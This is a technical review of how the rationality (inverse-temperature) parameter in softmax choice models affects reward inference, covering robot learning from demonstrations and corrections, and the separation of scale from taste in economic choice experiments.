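*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) simulated people who gave feedback about paths across a 10-by-10 grid. The tiles had four colors, and the reward gave each color a value. In a demonstration, the person steers through the grid. In a comparison, they pick the better of two paths, and in an emergency stop, they pick when a path should end. The softmax rule applies to all three kinds of feedback, with the options being the moves available at each step, the two paths, and the possible stopping times, respectively.

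Ghosal and colleagues first gave each simulated person four known rewards, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and chose the β that made this feedback most likely. They then held β at that value and inferred an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback. Because the first four rewards were known, β could not trade off against the reward's scale. The results therefore show how much a good estimate of β improves reward inference, but not that an analyst can get such an estimate from the same choices used to infer the reward.

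The main measure was regret, the amount a planner loses by optimizing the inferred reward instead of the true one. A regret of 0 means a perfect plan, and 1 means a plan no better than acting at random. When people were much noisier than the default of β = 1 implies, calibration greatly reduced regret, to about the level achieved with the true β. When people were less noisy than the default implies, the default had about the same regret as the other methods, although its estimates of the color values were less accurate.

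### Why overestimating β does more harm

This asymmetry is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem that a wrong constant β leaves the ordering intact, because the theorem assumes unlimited data and lets the recovered reward grow or shrink to make up for the error. Ghosal and colleagues used few choices and fixed the length of the reward vector at 1, so the reward couldn't shrink when the assumed β was too high.

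A small example shows what happens then, even with unlimited data. Suppose a person's true weights on two features are 0.6 and 0.8, and β = 1. Half of the choices are between options that differ by one unit of the first feature, and half are between options that differ by one unit of the second. The person takes the better option 65% of the time in the first case and 69% in the second. If the analyst requires weights of length 1, the best fits are:

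| Assumed β | Fitted weights | Ratio of second weight to first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.61 and 0.79 | 1.3 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.60 and 0.80 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.07 and 0.998 | 14 |

With β = 10, a weight of 0.6 would predict that the person chooses the better option 99.8% of the time, so each mistake greatly lowers the likelihood. Moving one weight close to zero avoids most of this penalty, and the other weight then has to be close to 1 because the weight vector has a fixed length. With β = 0.1, the model underestimates how consistent the person is in both cases, but the weights stay in nearly the right proportion.

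When data are scarce, a single mistake can have a large effect on the inferred reward. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if a person picks an option worse than the best by some gap, that choice has probability at most exp(−β × gap) under the true reward. For a gap of 1, this bound is 37% at β = 1 but 0.005% at β = 10. An analyst who assumes β = 10 will therefore nearly rule out the true reward after one such mistake.

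They also argue that assuming a low β is safe for people who never make mistakes, because the true reward then has the highest likelihood whatever the β. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the softmax rule, and the claim is false in general. If someone always chooses the better of two options whose true rewards differ by 0.1, a reward function in which they differ by 1 fits those choices better for any positive β. Their advice to err on the low side therefore depends on the experiments and on the argument about mistakes. In one experiment with demonstrations from short-sighted people, lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 brought the results closer to those obtained with the fitted β, and raising it to 5 made them worse.

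### People with systematic biases

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people whose mistakes followed a pattern. Some discounted the future too heavily, some cared mostly about the most intense moment of a path, and some overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Each person applied the softmax rule to these distorted values, so no single β could describe their behavior exactly.

Fitting β still reduced regret for the myopic people and for those who focused on intense moments. For people with both biases, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases. With a single bias, the fitted β often did much worse than the correct model, and for optimistic people it did no better than the default.

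To find out why, they compared the biased behavior with softmax behavior under many different rewards. In one case of extreme myopia, softmax could match the behavior closely, and the fitted β was nearly the same whichever reward the person had. The fitted β still led to a worse inferred reward than the correct model did, because nearly all the candidate rewards explained the behavior about equally well.

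Seven real people then gave demonstrations and comparisons for five known rewards each. Demonstrating was deliberately hard, because the marker moved six times a second and kept sliding if the person didn't press a key. The researchers fitted β on four of each person's rewards and tested it on the fifth. Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly.

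The benefit was clearest when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). A program that assumes people are equally reliable at every kind of feedback may keep requesting demonstrations when it would learn more from comparisons. In the simulations, comparisons were more informative at low β even when people were equally noisy in both kinds of feedback, because a demonstration offers so many options that a noisy person often picks an uninformative one. However, the 35 trials came from only seven people, so the p-values may overstate the evidence.

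*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured how much an analyst loses by assuming softmax when the person has a different bias. The experiments simulated behavior in 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, and the analyst had to infer which of 64 possible rewards the person had. The score was the negative logarithm of the probability the analyst finally assigned to the true reward, so lower is better. An analyst who ignored the behavior and treated all 64 rewards as equally likely would score log 64, or about 4.2.

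An analyst who assumed softmax with β = 10 could do worse than the starting guess. In one example from a separate grid task, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. The softmax analyst concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as valuable as the distant one. Chan and colleagues did not fit β in this comparison. A low enough value would have kept the analyst from doing worse than the starting guess, since at β = 0 behavior has no effect on the analyst's beliefs. But the analyst still would not have learned that the person was short-sighted.

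An approximate model of the bias often worked much better. In many cases, an analyst who knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one who assumed softmax. Mistaking one form of myopia for another did less harm than ignoring myopia.

When the analyst's model was correct, some biases made the reward easier to infer. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically under all four. Those who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, depending on how much they valued speed. Watching these short-sighted drivers gave the analyst about half the information needed to identify the reward, while watching the others gave almost none. All these results come from simulations, where the experimenters could give the analyst the right model.

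### When some people are more skilled than others

A separate noise parameter for each person makes sense when demonstrators differ in skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) describes IRLEED, a method that estimates each demonstrator's skill and the shared reward together. Demonstrator i follows a softmax rule with inverse temperature βᵢ and reward weights θ + εᵢ, where θ is the true reward weights and εᵢ is a personal bias.

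In IRLEED, βᵢ varies by person but not by state. The bias εᵢ acts on state features, so it can distort some states more than others, but it changes what the person seems to want, not how erratically they act. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) instead considers noise that varies by state. Its motivation is that softmax doesn't match actual behavior, and this mismatch limits robots that work with people.

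In IRLEED, demonstrations from people with a low βᵢ have less influence on the shared reward, but the data alone don't determine how much of their behavior comes from bias. A demonstrator's choices depend only on the product βᵢ(θ + εᵢ), so adding some vector to θ and subtracting it from every εᵢ changes no prediction. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is only one of many that maximize the likelihood and that they can't guarantee recovering it.

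The more general version of IRLEED uses a penalty to keep the demonstrators' individual biases small. With each βᵢ fixed, the sum of the squared biases is smallest when θ is the average of the demonstrators' apparent rewards. Individual biases then tend to cancel, but an error that everyone shares stays in the recovered reward.

Beliaev and Pedarsani ran their main test of reward recovery on a simulated grid, using 121 kinds of datasets, each with 40 demonstrations from each of five demonstrators. IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than those from a standard method that treats all demonstrations as coming from one expert. The demonstrators' biases averaged zero, which suits IRLEED. Its advantage was greatest when demonstrators had large reward biases and a high β, which suggests that modeling the biases mattered more than modeling the noise.

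Beliaev and Pedarsani also tested IRLEED on harder tasks, but they checked only how well the learned policy performed, not whether the learned reward was right. In a simulated moon landing with three noisy and biased demonstrators, IRLEED scored 128% of the best demonstrator's result, compared with 68% for the method it was built on. When all the demonstrators were good, the two methods did about equally well.

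In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) simulated demonstrators whose skill depends on the situation. The demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, some of which could shorten the trip. In one experiment, each demonstrator understood a different portal and ignored the other 19. They then measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the optimum under the recovered reward, where 0 means that this policy is also optimal under that reward.

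The error of a softmax method with β set to 1 for every demonstrator fell only from 0.564 with one demonstrator to 0.550 with all 20. Kim and colleagues proposed a method that assumes no particular form of noise. The analyst sets a limit on how far from optimal each demonstrator might be and keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within that limit. The method's error fell from 0.389 to 0.043.

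They found a similar difference with a language model that learned to judge chains of arithmetic tool calls from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one tool. On average, the softmax method preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one 32% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, while the new method did so 70% of the time.

Kim and colleagues did not fit β, so their experiments don't test whether fitting it would have helped the softmax method. In the portal task, it probably wouldn't have helped much, because the demonstrators were about equally skilled overall. Fitting a separate β for each person at each portal could make the inferred reward less accurate. Suppose 19 demonstrators walk past a portal worth taking and one goes in, and the reward can favor either action. A reward that favors walking past can fit 19 choices almost perfectly and treat the other as a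 coin flip, for a log-likelihood of about −0.7. The correct reward would have to treat 19 choices as coin flips, for a log-likelihood of about −13. The wrong reward would therefore fit better, even though the demonstrators' skill does vary by state.

The new method avoids this because its limits apply to every demonstrator, so it can't dismiss the one who took the portal. But these limits have to come from outside the demonstrations. If nobody knows how skilled the demonstrators are, the analyst has to tune the limits by trial and error.

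### Low β as a warning

Unlike the methods above, which attribute a low β to the person, Bobu and colleagues treat it as a sign of a possible fault in the robot's list of rewards. They call β "situational confidence", meaning how well any reward on the list explains what the person just did. The robot re-estimates β for each demonstration or physical correction.

For demonstrations, the robot keeps a joint belief, which is a table of probabilities with one cell for every combination of reward and β. Their version had 19 sets of reward weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. After a demonstration, the robot

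1. calculates how likely the demonstration would be under each combination,
2. multiplies the probability in each cell by this likelihood, and
3. rescales the table so that the probabilities add up to one.

All the sets of reward weights have length 1, so the robot can compare the β values of different rewards.

Suppose a robot can carry a cup along three paths. Path A goes around a laptop, path B stays low over the table and passes above the laptop, and path C stays well away from the person's body. The person likes C best, then A, then B. But the robot considers only two rewards. The laptop reward gives A a value of 1 and the others 0. The table reward gives B a value of 1, C 0.5 and A 0. The robot initially assigns the laptop reward a probability of 70%, and the person repeatedly demonstrates C.

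If the robot assumes β = 3, it will take each demonstration as strong evidence for the table reward. If it starts with equal probabilities on β = 3 and β = 0, its belief changes much less:

| Demonstrations of path C | Probability of the table reward, β fixed at 3 | Probability of the table reward, β inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 62% | 37% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 31% |

Neither reward explains path C well, so the probability of β = 0 rises to 80% after one demonstration and 99% after five. At β = 0 the demonstrations can't favor either reward, so the robot stays close to its original belief.

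Bobu and colleagues tested the full method with 12 people who guided a robot arm as it moved a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's possible rewards covered smoothness of movement and distance from the table and from a laptop. When people aimed to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right reward with a high β from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When people aimed to keep the cup away from their bodies, which the robot's rewards didn't cover, the robot gave the rewards almost equal probability and put most of the probability for β on its lowest values.

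### Learning from physical corrections

A robot that learns from a push while it is moving has no time to update a large table. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β from how much effort the person wastes. They assume that people want to improve the movement without pushing harder than they need to. The robot finds the gentlest push, u*, that would have changed its known features by the same amount as the actual push, u. It then calculates

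β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, λ is the assumed penalty on effort, and ‖u‖² is the squared size of the push. The reward weights cancel because both pushes have the same effect on the robot's features. If the robot's only feature is height above the table, a push straight down wastes little effort and gives a high β. A mostly sideways push that also lowers the arm gives a low β, because the person was probably trying to change something else.

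Another 12 people each made single corrections to the arm. Estimated β was significantly higher when the robot's features included the one the person wanted to correct (p = 0.0017). The corrections also accidentally changed other features, so a robot that gave every push equal weight would have learned things nobody meant to teach. Bobu and colleagues used these data to convert β into a probability that the robot's features could explain a push, and the robot then scaled its learning by that probability.

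Another study with 12 participants tested this method while the robot was learning. In two tasks, the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in two others it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot knew about the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. Participants used both this method and a standard one with a fixed β, without knowing how either worked. They first watched the movement they were to teach, so everyone had the same goal.

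When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β led to movements closer to the goal than the fixed β did (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, there was no significant difference (p = 0.9991), so the extra caution didn't noticeably impair learning. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. The method reduced incorrect learning but couldn't teach the robot a feature it lacked.

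### Adding the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) use a threshold for β to decide when a robot should ask for help with a gap in its rewards. If a correction gives a β above the threshold, the robot adjusts the weights on its existing features. If β is below the threshold, it asks the person to teach it a new feature.

The person teaches the robot a new feature with "feature traces". To teach it to avoid a laptop, for example, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away, then repeats this in other directions. The feature should decrease from the start of each trace to the end. A neural network learns the feature using a softmax rule that allows for some mistakes in this order. The robot adds the feature to its reward with a weight of zero, then uses the original correction to adjust the weight.

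In three tasks with a real robot arm, this method learned more accurate rewards at every amount of data tested than a neural network that had to infer the whole reward from demonstrations. Twelve other people, all with technical backgrounds, taught features in a simulator because the pandemic prevented work with the real robot. Rewards that used their features were still more accurate than those the standard method learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

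These experiments show that people can supply a missing feature once the robot has identified the need for one. But the experimenters chose the missing feature in each task and told people what to teach, so the results don't show how often the β threshold would detect a real gap. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* also leaves open whether people could teach a preference they had never put into words, or one as abstract as comfort.

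### When β gives the wrong signal

A high β doesn't guarantee that the robot has inferred the right reward. In another version of the cup task, Bobu and colleagues again asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies but changed the starting position. Some of the paths also stayed away from the laptop, and from these the robot inferred with high confidence that people wanted to protect the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop, and their paths gave a low β. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence, but it still slightly favored the laptop reward.

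Bobu and colleagues say that perhaps the biggest limitation of their method is that a wrong reward can fit a demonstration if the mismatch is treated as slight noise. The problem gets worse as the robot considers more rewards, because one of them is more likely to fit any given demonstration by accident. They suggest collecting many varied demonstrations, since a wrong reward is less likely to explain them all.

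The opposite error occurred when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The robot had the right feature, which summed the cup's distance from the table along the path. The best path under this measure drops to the table at once and then moves sideways, but most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot therefore treated their demonstrations as erratic. The one demonstration that Bobu and colleagues examined on its own didn't clearly identify the reward, but all 12 together did.

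The robot therefore can't determine from a low β whether its reward or its model of the person is wrong. Short-sighted people can also produce a low β, because their choices can look like noise even under the correct reward. A robot that always responded to a low β by asking for a new feature would then ask people to teach it one when none was missing.

### What lowering β can and can't do

Ghosal and colleagues found that a fitted β led to better rewards, while Bobu and colleagues found that it mainly kept a robot from learning bad ones. The results differ because the programs had different candidate rewards to choose from. In the colored grid, the true reward was always among the candidates or very close to one of them. A suitable β kept a few mistakes in the feedback from ruling it out, so the rest of the feedback could still identify it. In the cup tasks with a missing feature, no candidate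 was right, and the robot could often do no better than ignore the feedback.

In the example with three paths, the robot with β fixed at 3 switches from A to B after one demonstration, so it carries the cup over the laptop, the path the person likes least. The robot that infers β keeps using A, the person's second choice. Neither robot will ever choose C, the person's first choice. If p is the probability of the table reward, B has an expected value of p and C has an expected value of p/2, so C is always worse than B, regardless of β. After five demonstrations, the robot that infers β ranks C last. To rank C first, a robot needs a reward that accounts for distance from the person's body.

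## Telling noise from taste in economic choice experiments

The robotics researchers could check a fitted β because they knew what people were trying to do. Economists and marketing researchers who run choice experiments usually don't know this. They ask people to choose between options described by their attributes, such as a 20-minute route that costs $2 and a 10-minute route that costs $4. They usually assume the reward is a weighted sum of the attributes. Economists call the weights "tastes" and β "scale", and the coefficients they estimate are tastes multiplied by β.

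Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, warned marketing researchers that coefficients from two samples will differ if noise differs, even if tastes are identical. For example, an analyst who compares only the cost coefficients of commuters and tourists may conclude that tourists care less about money when they just choose less consistently.

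### Testing whether two groups share the same tastes

If only the noise differs, every coefficient in one sample is the same multiple of the matching coefficient in the other. This multiple, the relative scale, is one group's β divided by the other's. Swait and Louviere proposed a test of this pattern that standard software can run:

1. Fit the model to each sample separately and add the two log-likelihoods.
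2. Fit both samples together with one set of coefficients, but multiply them by an unknown relative scale in the second sample.
3. Double the drop in log-likelihood between steps 1 and 2. If tastes are equal, this number approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. With K coefficients it has K − 1 degrees of freedom, because the separate fits use 2K parameters and the joint fit uses K + 1. A large value means that tastes differ.
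4. If the samples pass, fit them together again with the relative scale fixed at 1. A large further drop means that the noise differs.

*Small-sample properties of tests for heteroscedasticity in the conditional logit model* (Hole, 2006) compared several tests for unequal noise and found that this kind of likelihood comparison works well in moderately sized samples.

The test can't show whether a group with smaller coefficients chooses more erratically or cares less about everything. It can also miss real differences in taste. *Discrete choice models* (Davis, Burton and Kragt, 2016) simulated two groups of 5,000 people who each chose once among three options. Group A cared about four attributes, while Group B cared only about the last two and chose more erratically.

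| Attribute | A, fitted separately | B, fitted separately | Joint fit, for A | Joint fit, for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 2 | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 4 | −0.41 | −0.13 | −0.41 | −0.13 |

The joint fit had almost exactly the same log-likelihood as the separate fits, so the test did not reject equal tastes (p = 0.9995). If B shared A's tastes, its first two coefficients would be about 0.04 and −0.04 instead of zero, and 5,000 choices are too few to detect such a small difference. An analyst would probably report that the groups want the same things and that B is just less careful.

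The test can fail to reject equal tastes when one group chooses at random, whatever the other group's tastes are. In a real survey about ways to compensate for damage to marine wildlife, Davis and colleagues picked out 68 of the 318 respondents because their choices looked random. The test did not reject equal tastes for these 68 people and the other 250 (p = 0.08), but the estimated relative scale was about 0.00000002, which is so small that any tastes multiplied by it predict random choice.

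### Conclusions that depend on the normalization

In a joint fit, the analyst has to set β to 1 for one of the groups. Davis and colleagues show that this arbitrary decision can change which attributes seem to matter. In the simulation above, all four attributes were statistically significant when β was set to 1 for A, but only the last two were significant when it was set to 1 for B.

In another simulated dataset, the software sorted people into a steadier and a more erratic group with the same tastes. The four coefficients were 4.4 to 7.7 standard errors from zero when β was set to 1 for the steadier group, but only 1.7 to 1.8, below the usual threshold of 1.96, when β was set to 1 for the erratic group. The log-likelihood was −4,098.49 both times because the two versions make identical predictions.

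This happens because the second group's coefficients equal the first group's multiplied by the estimated relative scale, so error in that estimate carries over to them. When Davis and colleagues repeated this with data that gave a more precise estimate of the relative scale, all four attributes stayed significant under both normalizations.

They interpret the loss of significance in the first simulation as a sign that group B does not value the first two attributes. That is true of the simulated people, but the joint fit can't show it because it assumes that B has the same tastes as A. Under that assumption, as long as the relative scale is positive, an attribute that has no effect in one group has no effect in the other. An analyst can avoid the contradiction by comparing the log-likelihood with and without the attribute, which gives the same answer under both normalizations.

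Davis and colleagues recommend reporting the coefficients for every group. They reviewed 15 papers that used models with separate noise groups, and none discussed whether its conclusions would hold under a different normalization. When they checked this in three published analyses, the interpretation barely changed.

### Do people differ in noise or in taste?

The most common model of individual differences, the mixed logit, lets tastes vary from person to person, usually following a normal distribution, but gives everyone the same β. Jordan Louviere and several coauthors argued that people differ largely in how erratically they choose, so one person's coefficients are all larger than another's by the same factor. If noise were the only difference, everyone would be willing to pay the same amount for a faster route or a fresher pizza.

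Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, combined the two views in a single model. In the notation used here, the coefficients of person n are

wₙ = βₙθ + gηₙ + (1 − g)βₙηₙ

θ is the average person's tastes, and ηₙ is the person's departure from them, which follows a normal distribution. βₙ is the person's inverse temperature. It follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm is normal, and it averages 1. The number g, between 0 and 1, determines how far βₙ also multiplies individual departures in taste. At g = 0, the formula becomes βₙ(θ + ηₙ), so βₙ multiplies all of a person's tastes. If βₙ is 1 for everyone, the model is an ordinary mixed logit. If every ηₙ is zero, people differ only in noise.

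Fiebig and colleagues fitted these models to ten surveys about medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. In one survey about genetic tests, a model with no individual differences had a log-likelihood of −3,717. Letting only the noise vary raised it to −3,223 with one extra parameter. Letting tastes vary instead raised it to −2,500 with 66 extra parameters, and the combined model raised it by another 20 with two more parameters.

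In all ten surveys, the model with the best BIC was one in which noise varied between people. In seven, it was the combined model. In the other three, it was a model in which people also differed in their general liking for each option, but not in how they weighed the attributes.

The combined model did best on people the mixed logit fitted badly. In one pizza survey, 24 of the 328 respondents chose fresh ingredients whenever they could, 27 always chose the cheaper pizza, and others seemed to choose almost at random. If one of two identical pizza services switches to fresh ingredients and charges $4 more, the combined model predicts that 8% of people will almost certainly choose it and 5% will almost certainly avoid it. The mixed logit predicts hardly anyone at either extreme. Yet the two models made nearly identical predictions about total demand.

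Fiebig and colleagues also tested BIC on 40 simulated datasets in which only tastes varied, and it wrongly indicated varying noise in 5 of them. The Akaike criterion, which penalizes extra parameters less, did so in 19. However, the simulated tastes followed a normal distribution, as the models assumed, so the test couldn't show how the criteria perform when real tastes are distributed differently.

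### Why better fit doesn't settle it

Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, accept that people may differ in noise but argue that random coefficients models can't measure those differences. Each person's choices reveal only the product of β and tastes, so a survey can reveal at most how that product varies across the population. Two models that imply the same distribution of products will fit equally well, even if the variation comes from noise in one and from taste in the other.

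They demonstrated this with a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in time and cost. They fitted models with and without varying noise, under different assumptions about how tastes vary:

| Assumed distribution of tastes | Log-likelihood, same β for everyone | Log-likelihood, β varies |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, correlated | −9,654.0 | −9,347.3 |
| Lognormal, uncorrelated | −9,462.8 | −9,326.5 |
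| Lognormal, correlated | −9,326.7 | −9,323.9 |

With normally distributed tastes, letting β vary across people improves the fit by 307 points, but even a gain this large may not show that people differ in noise. A normal distribution suits these tastes badly, since the model with a single β implies that about 37% of people prefer longer trips. Multiplying a normal taste by a lognormal β changes the shape of the distribution, and that alone may explain the better fit.

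In the lognormal rows, letting β vary doesn't bring this advantage, because the product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal and the shape stays the same. It only makes the time and cost coefficients rise and fall together, which correlated tastes can also do. The model with correlated tastes and one β therefore fits as well as the model with uncorrelated tastes and varying β (−9,326.7 and −9,326.5), and both have five parameters.

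In the model with varying β, noise accounts for 95% of the variance in the logarithm of the time coefficient and 61% of the variance in the logarithm of the cost coefficient, while in the other model it accounts for none of the variance in either coefficient for the same people.

Assuming that all the variation is noise can also distort the estimated tastes. Letting only β vary raised the log-likelihood by 1,121 points over a model in which everyone is identical, but it also lowered the estimated value of an hour of travel time from 37.91 to 8.65 kroner. The large improvement in fit is not a reason to trust the new value, because the model still fitted about 900 points worse than the best models in the table.

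Hess and Rose were responding partly to Greene and Hensher (2010), who, in *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?*, interpret the two kinds of variation as separately measured. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, explain why that interpretation is wrong. People who respond strongly to a rebate on an efficient appliance may also respond strongly to cheap financing, because both save money. People who dislike borrowing may want the rebate but not the loan. Differences in noise add a third source of correlation, since they make both coefficients larger for some people than for others. If the overall correlation is 0.3, researchers can't tell from the data how much came from each source.

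A mixed logit with ten attributes can have 45 correlations between tastes. Most versions of the generalized model assume that tastes are uncorrelated, which leaves only variation in β to account for all 45. The estimated variation in β therefore includes the effect of any correlation it can reproduce, whatever the cause.

Hess and Train also object that Fiebig and colleagues don't multiply each option's constant by β. This constant measures how much people like the option apart from its listed attributes. Fiebig and colleagues left the constants unscaled because scaling them often made the estimates unstable, and because people may disagree about whether an option is attractive at all. But a person who chooses more erratically should respond less to everything in the reward, including the constants, so a parameter that scales only some of the coefficients doesn't measure noise in the usual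 sense.

An analyst can still test whether the correlations have the pattern that noise alone would produce. Hess and Train say that if the test doesn't reject that pattern, noise remains a possible explanation, but so does any combination of tastes that produces the same correlations.

### Noise that depends on the question

Hess and Rose's objection applies to noise that varies between people for unrecorded reasons. Analysts can more safely link the noise to something they have recorded, such as the question each person answered, although tastes may vary with it too. Louviere et al. warn that the set of questions a person receives can affect both how variable their choices are and how sensitive to price they seem.

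Noise should be lower when one option is dominant, meaning that it is at least as good as the others on every attribute. An example is a route that is both faster and cheaper. *Detecting dominance in stated choice data and accounting for dominance-based scale differences* (Bliemer, Rose and Chorus, 2017) describes an earlier study by Bradley and Daly that estimated a separate β for each question in a survey. The question with a dominant option had a much higher β than the others.

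Bliemer and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. When one route is both faster and cheaper, the question is easier, so people make fewer mistakes. Differences in taste also stop mattering, because a person who cares mostly about time and a person who cares mostly about money will both choose that route. In other questions, these two people may choose differently, and a model that gives everyone the same tastes has to treat their disagreement as noise.

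They then simulated 2,500 people who answered eight questions each. The simulated people followed the softmax rule with β = 1, except that they always took a dominant option if there was one. Fitting one β to all the questions gave these results:

| Questions with a dominant option | Time coefficient, per minute | Cost coefficient, per dollar | Implied value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | −0.20 | −1.20 | $10.00 |
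| 0% | −0.20 | −1.19 | $9.90 |
| 25% | −0.25 | −1.46 | $10.15 |
| 68% | −0.37 | −2.14 | $10.49 |
| 72% | −0.40 | −2.24 | $10.60 |

Having many dominant options mainly affects scale. The coefficients nearly double, so the model would greatly overstate how predictable choices are in questions that involve a real trade-off. The value of time also changes, but by at most about 6%.

As a remedy, Bliemer and colleagues let β depend on a measure of how hard the trade-off is. For each option, they add up how much worse it is than the alternatives on each attribute, and call this sum its regret. Suppose one route takes 10 minutes and costs $4, and another takes 25 minutes and costs $1. With the true coefficients, the first route's regret is 3.6, for the extra $3, and the second's is 3.0, for the extra 15 minutes. The measure M divides the smallest regret by the average, which gives 3.0/3.3, or 0.91.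 A dominant option has no regret, so M is zero. The model then sets

β(s) = M^(−k)

and estimates k from the choices. If k is positive, β(s) is higher in easier questions. In the simulation with 25% dominant options, k was 0.13, which makes β(s) about 1.01 in the example and 4.9 in questions with a dominant option. (It stays finite because the software uses a smoothed version of M.) The estimated value of time was then $9.94, which did not differ significantly from $10. With 68% or 72% dominant options, however, the estimates remained too high, at $10.43 and $10.63.

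An earlier model by Swait and Adamowicz measures difficulty by the entropy of the predicted choices. This can make easy questions look hard. If two routes cost the same but one takes 10 minutes and the other 11, softmax with the coefficients above predicts a 55–45 split, whose entropy is close to the maximum. But the faster route is clearly better, and M is zero.

Bliemer and colleagues also surveyed 360 real people, who answered 16 questions each. Respondents chose the worse route in 75 of about 2,700 answers to questions with a dominant route, or 2.8%. Across all answers, the regret model raised the log-likelihood from −2,115.6 to −2,099.4, and k was positive but small, at 0.055. After Bliemer and colleagues removed the 51 people who had ever chosen a worse route, k rose to 0.54 and the log-likelihood gain to 108 points. That comparison favors their model, because it keeps only people who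 never chose the worse route when one route was dominant.

The results were less consistent when they analyzed the four sets of questions separately. The estimate of k was about 0.7 in two sets and slightly negative in the other two, which would mean more noise in easier questions. The estimated value of an hour ranged from $7.33 to $11.12 even with the regret model. A correct model of the noise should have given similar values for all four sets, so either the formula for β(s) is wrong or the questions also changed how people weighed time against money.

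The evidence that other kinds of difficulty increase noise is weaker. Fiebig and colleagues calculated how much of the improvement from modeling individual differences they could get by letting only β vary. The share was 71% for mobile phones and 40 to 66% for medical tests, but only 13 to 23% for pizza, holidays and charge cards. They suggested that noise varies more when the options are complex. But Hess and Train's objection applies to these shares too. Direct measures of complexity, such as the number of attributes and options, also didn't help explain the noise.

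Asking the same people a different kind of question can also change the noise. Davis and colleagues analyzed a survey in which 52 members of Chilean fishing organizations picked the most and least important reasons for not monitoring their fishing grounds. A single β for both kinds of answer fitted badly (p = 0.0009). With a separate β for each, the test did not reject equal tastes (p = 0.27), and β was 37% as large for the least important reasons as for the most important. Some of this difference may still be taste, because one reason had a clearly positive coefficient in the "most important" answers and a slightly negative one in the "least important" answers.

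The route survey shows most directly why a single temperature fails. One of the four sets contained no dominant routes, and the softmax model fitted to it with one β has a cost coefficient of −1.17 per dollar. For two 15-minute routes costing $2 and $3, this model predicts that people will choose the cheaper one 76% of the time. Another set included exactly this question, and 98.9% of respondents chose the cheaper route.

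Differences in taste may explain part of the difference. In a question from the first set, 79% of respondents accepted a trip that was 10 minutes longer to save $3. The other 21% may have made a mistake, or they may value their time at more than $18 an hour. But when two trips take the same time and one costs a dollar more, nobody who dislikes paying has a reason to choose the more expensive one. An analyst who fits one reward to everyone therefore needs a higher β for the question without a trade-off, even if each person is equally careful in both.

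## Extra data that separate reward from noise

Choices between the same two options reveal only the product of β(s) and the reward gap. To find both factors, the analyst needs another measurement that depends on them differently.

### A known bonus

The simplest remedy is to add something of known value to one option. Take the earlier noisy state, where the options differ by one unit of y and the log-odds of taking the better one are 0.5. Suppose the analyst adds one unit of x, which is worth 1, to the better option, and the log-odds rise to 0.75. Then

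β(s) × gap = 0.5

β(s) × (gap + 1) = 0.75

Subtracting one equation from the other gives β(s) = 0.25, so the gap is 2. Both values are correct. The model with a constant β had given y a value of 0.5.

Repeating the original choice doesn't separate reward from noise, because the true values and the alternative, a gap of 0.5 with β(s) = 1, both predict a 62% share. With the bonus, the true values predict 68% and the alternative predicts 82%.

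Estimating β(s) precisely with a small bonus takes a lot of data. With 100 choices with the bonus and 100 without it, the standard error of β(s) is about 0.30, which is larger than β(s) itself. A bonus of 8 would raise the log-odds to 2.5 and cut the standard error to about 0.05.

The method depends on three assumptions. First, the person values the bonus as the analyst supposes. If a unit of x is worth only 0.5 to them, the log-odds rise to 0.625, and the analyst infers a β(s) of 0.125 and a gap of 4. This does little harm if the analyst overvalues the bonus by the same factor in every state, because only the units change. Second, the bonus adds to the rest of the reward, which it may not do if the option already contains plenty of x. Third, the bonus doesn't change the noise. If the person takes more care when more is at stake, and β(s) rises to 0.3, the log-odds become 0.9, and the analyst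 infers a β(s) of 0.4 and a gap of 1.25. Large bonuses give more precise estimates but are more likely to change the noise.

Trying several bonus sizes is a partial check. Under these assumptions, the log-odds rise in a straight line as the bonus grows, but they can also do so when the noise changes. For example, if β(s) were 0.25 with no bonus, 0.3 with a bonus of 1 and 0.325 with a bonus of 2, the log-odds would be 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3.

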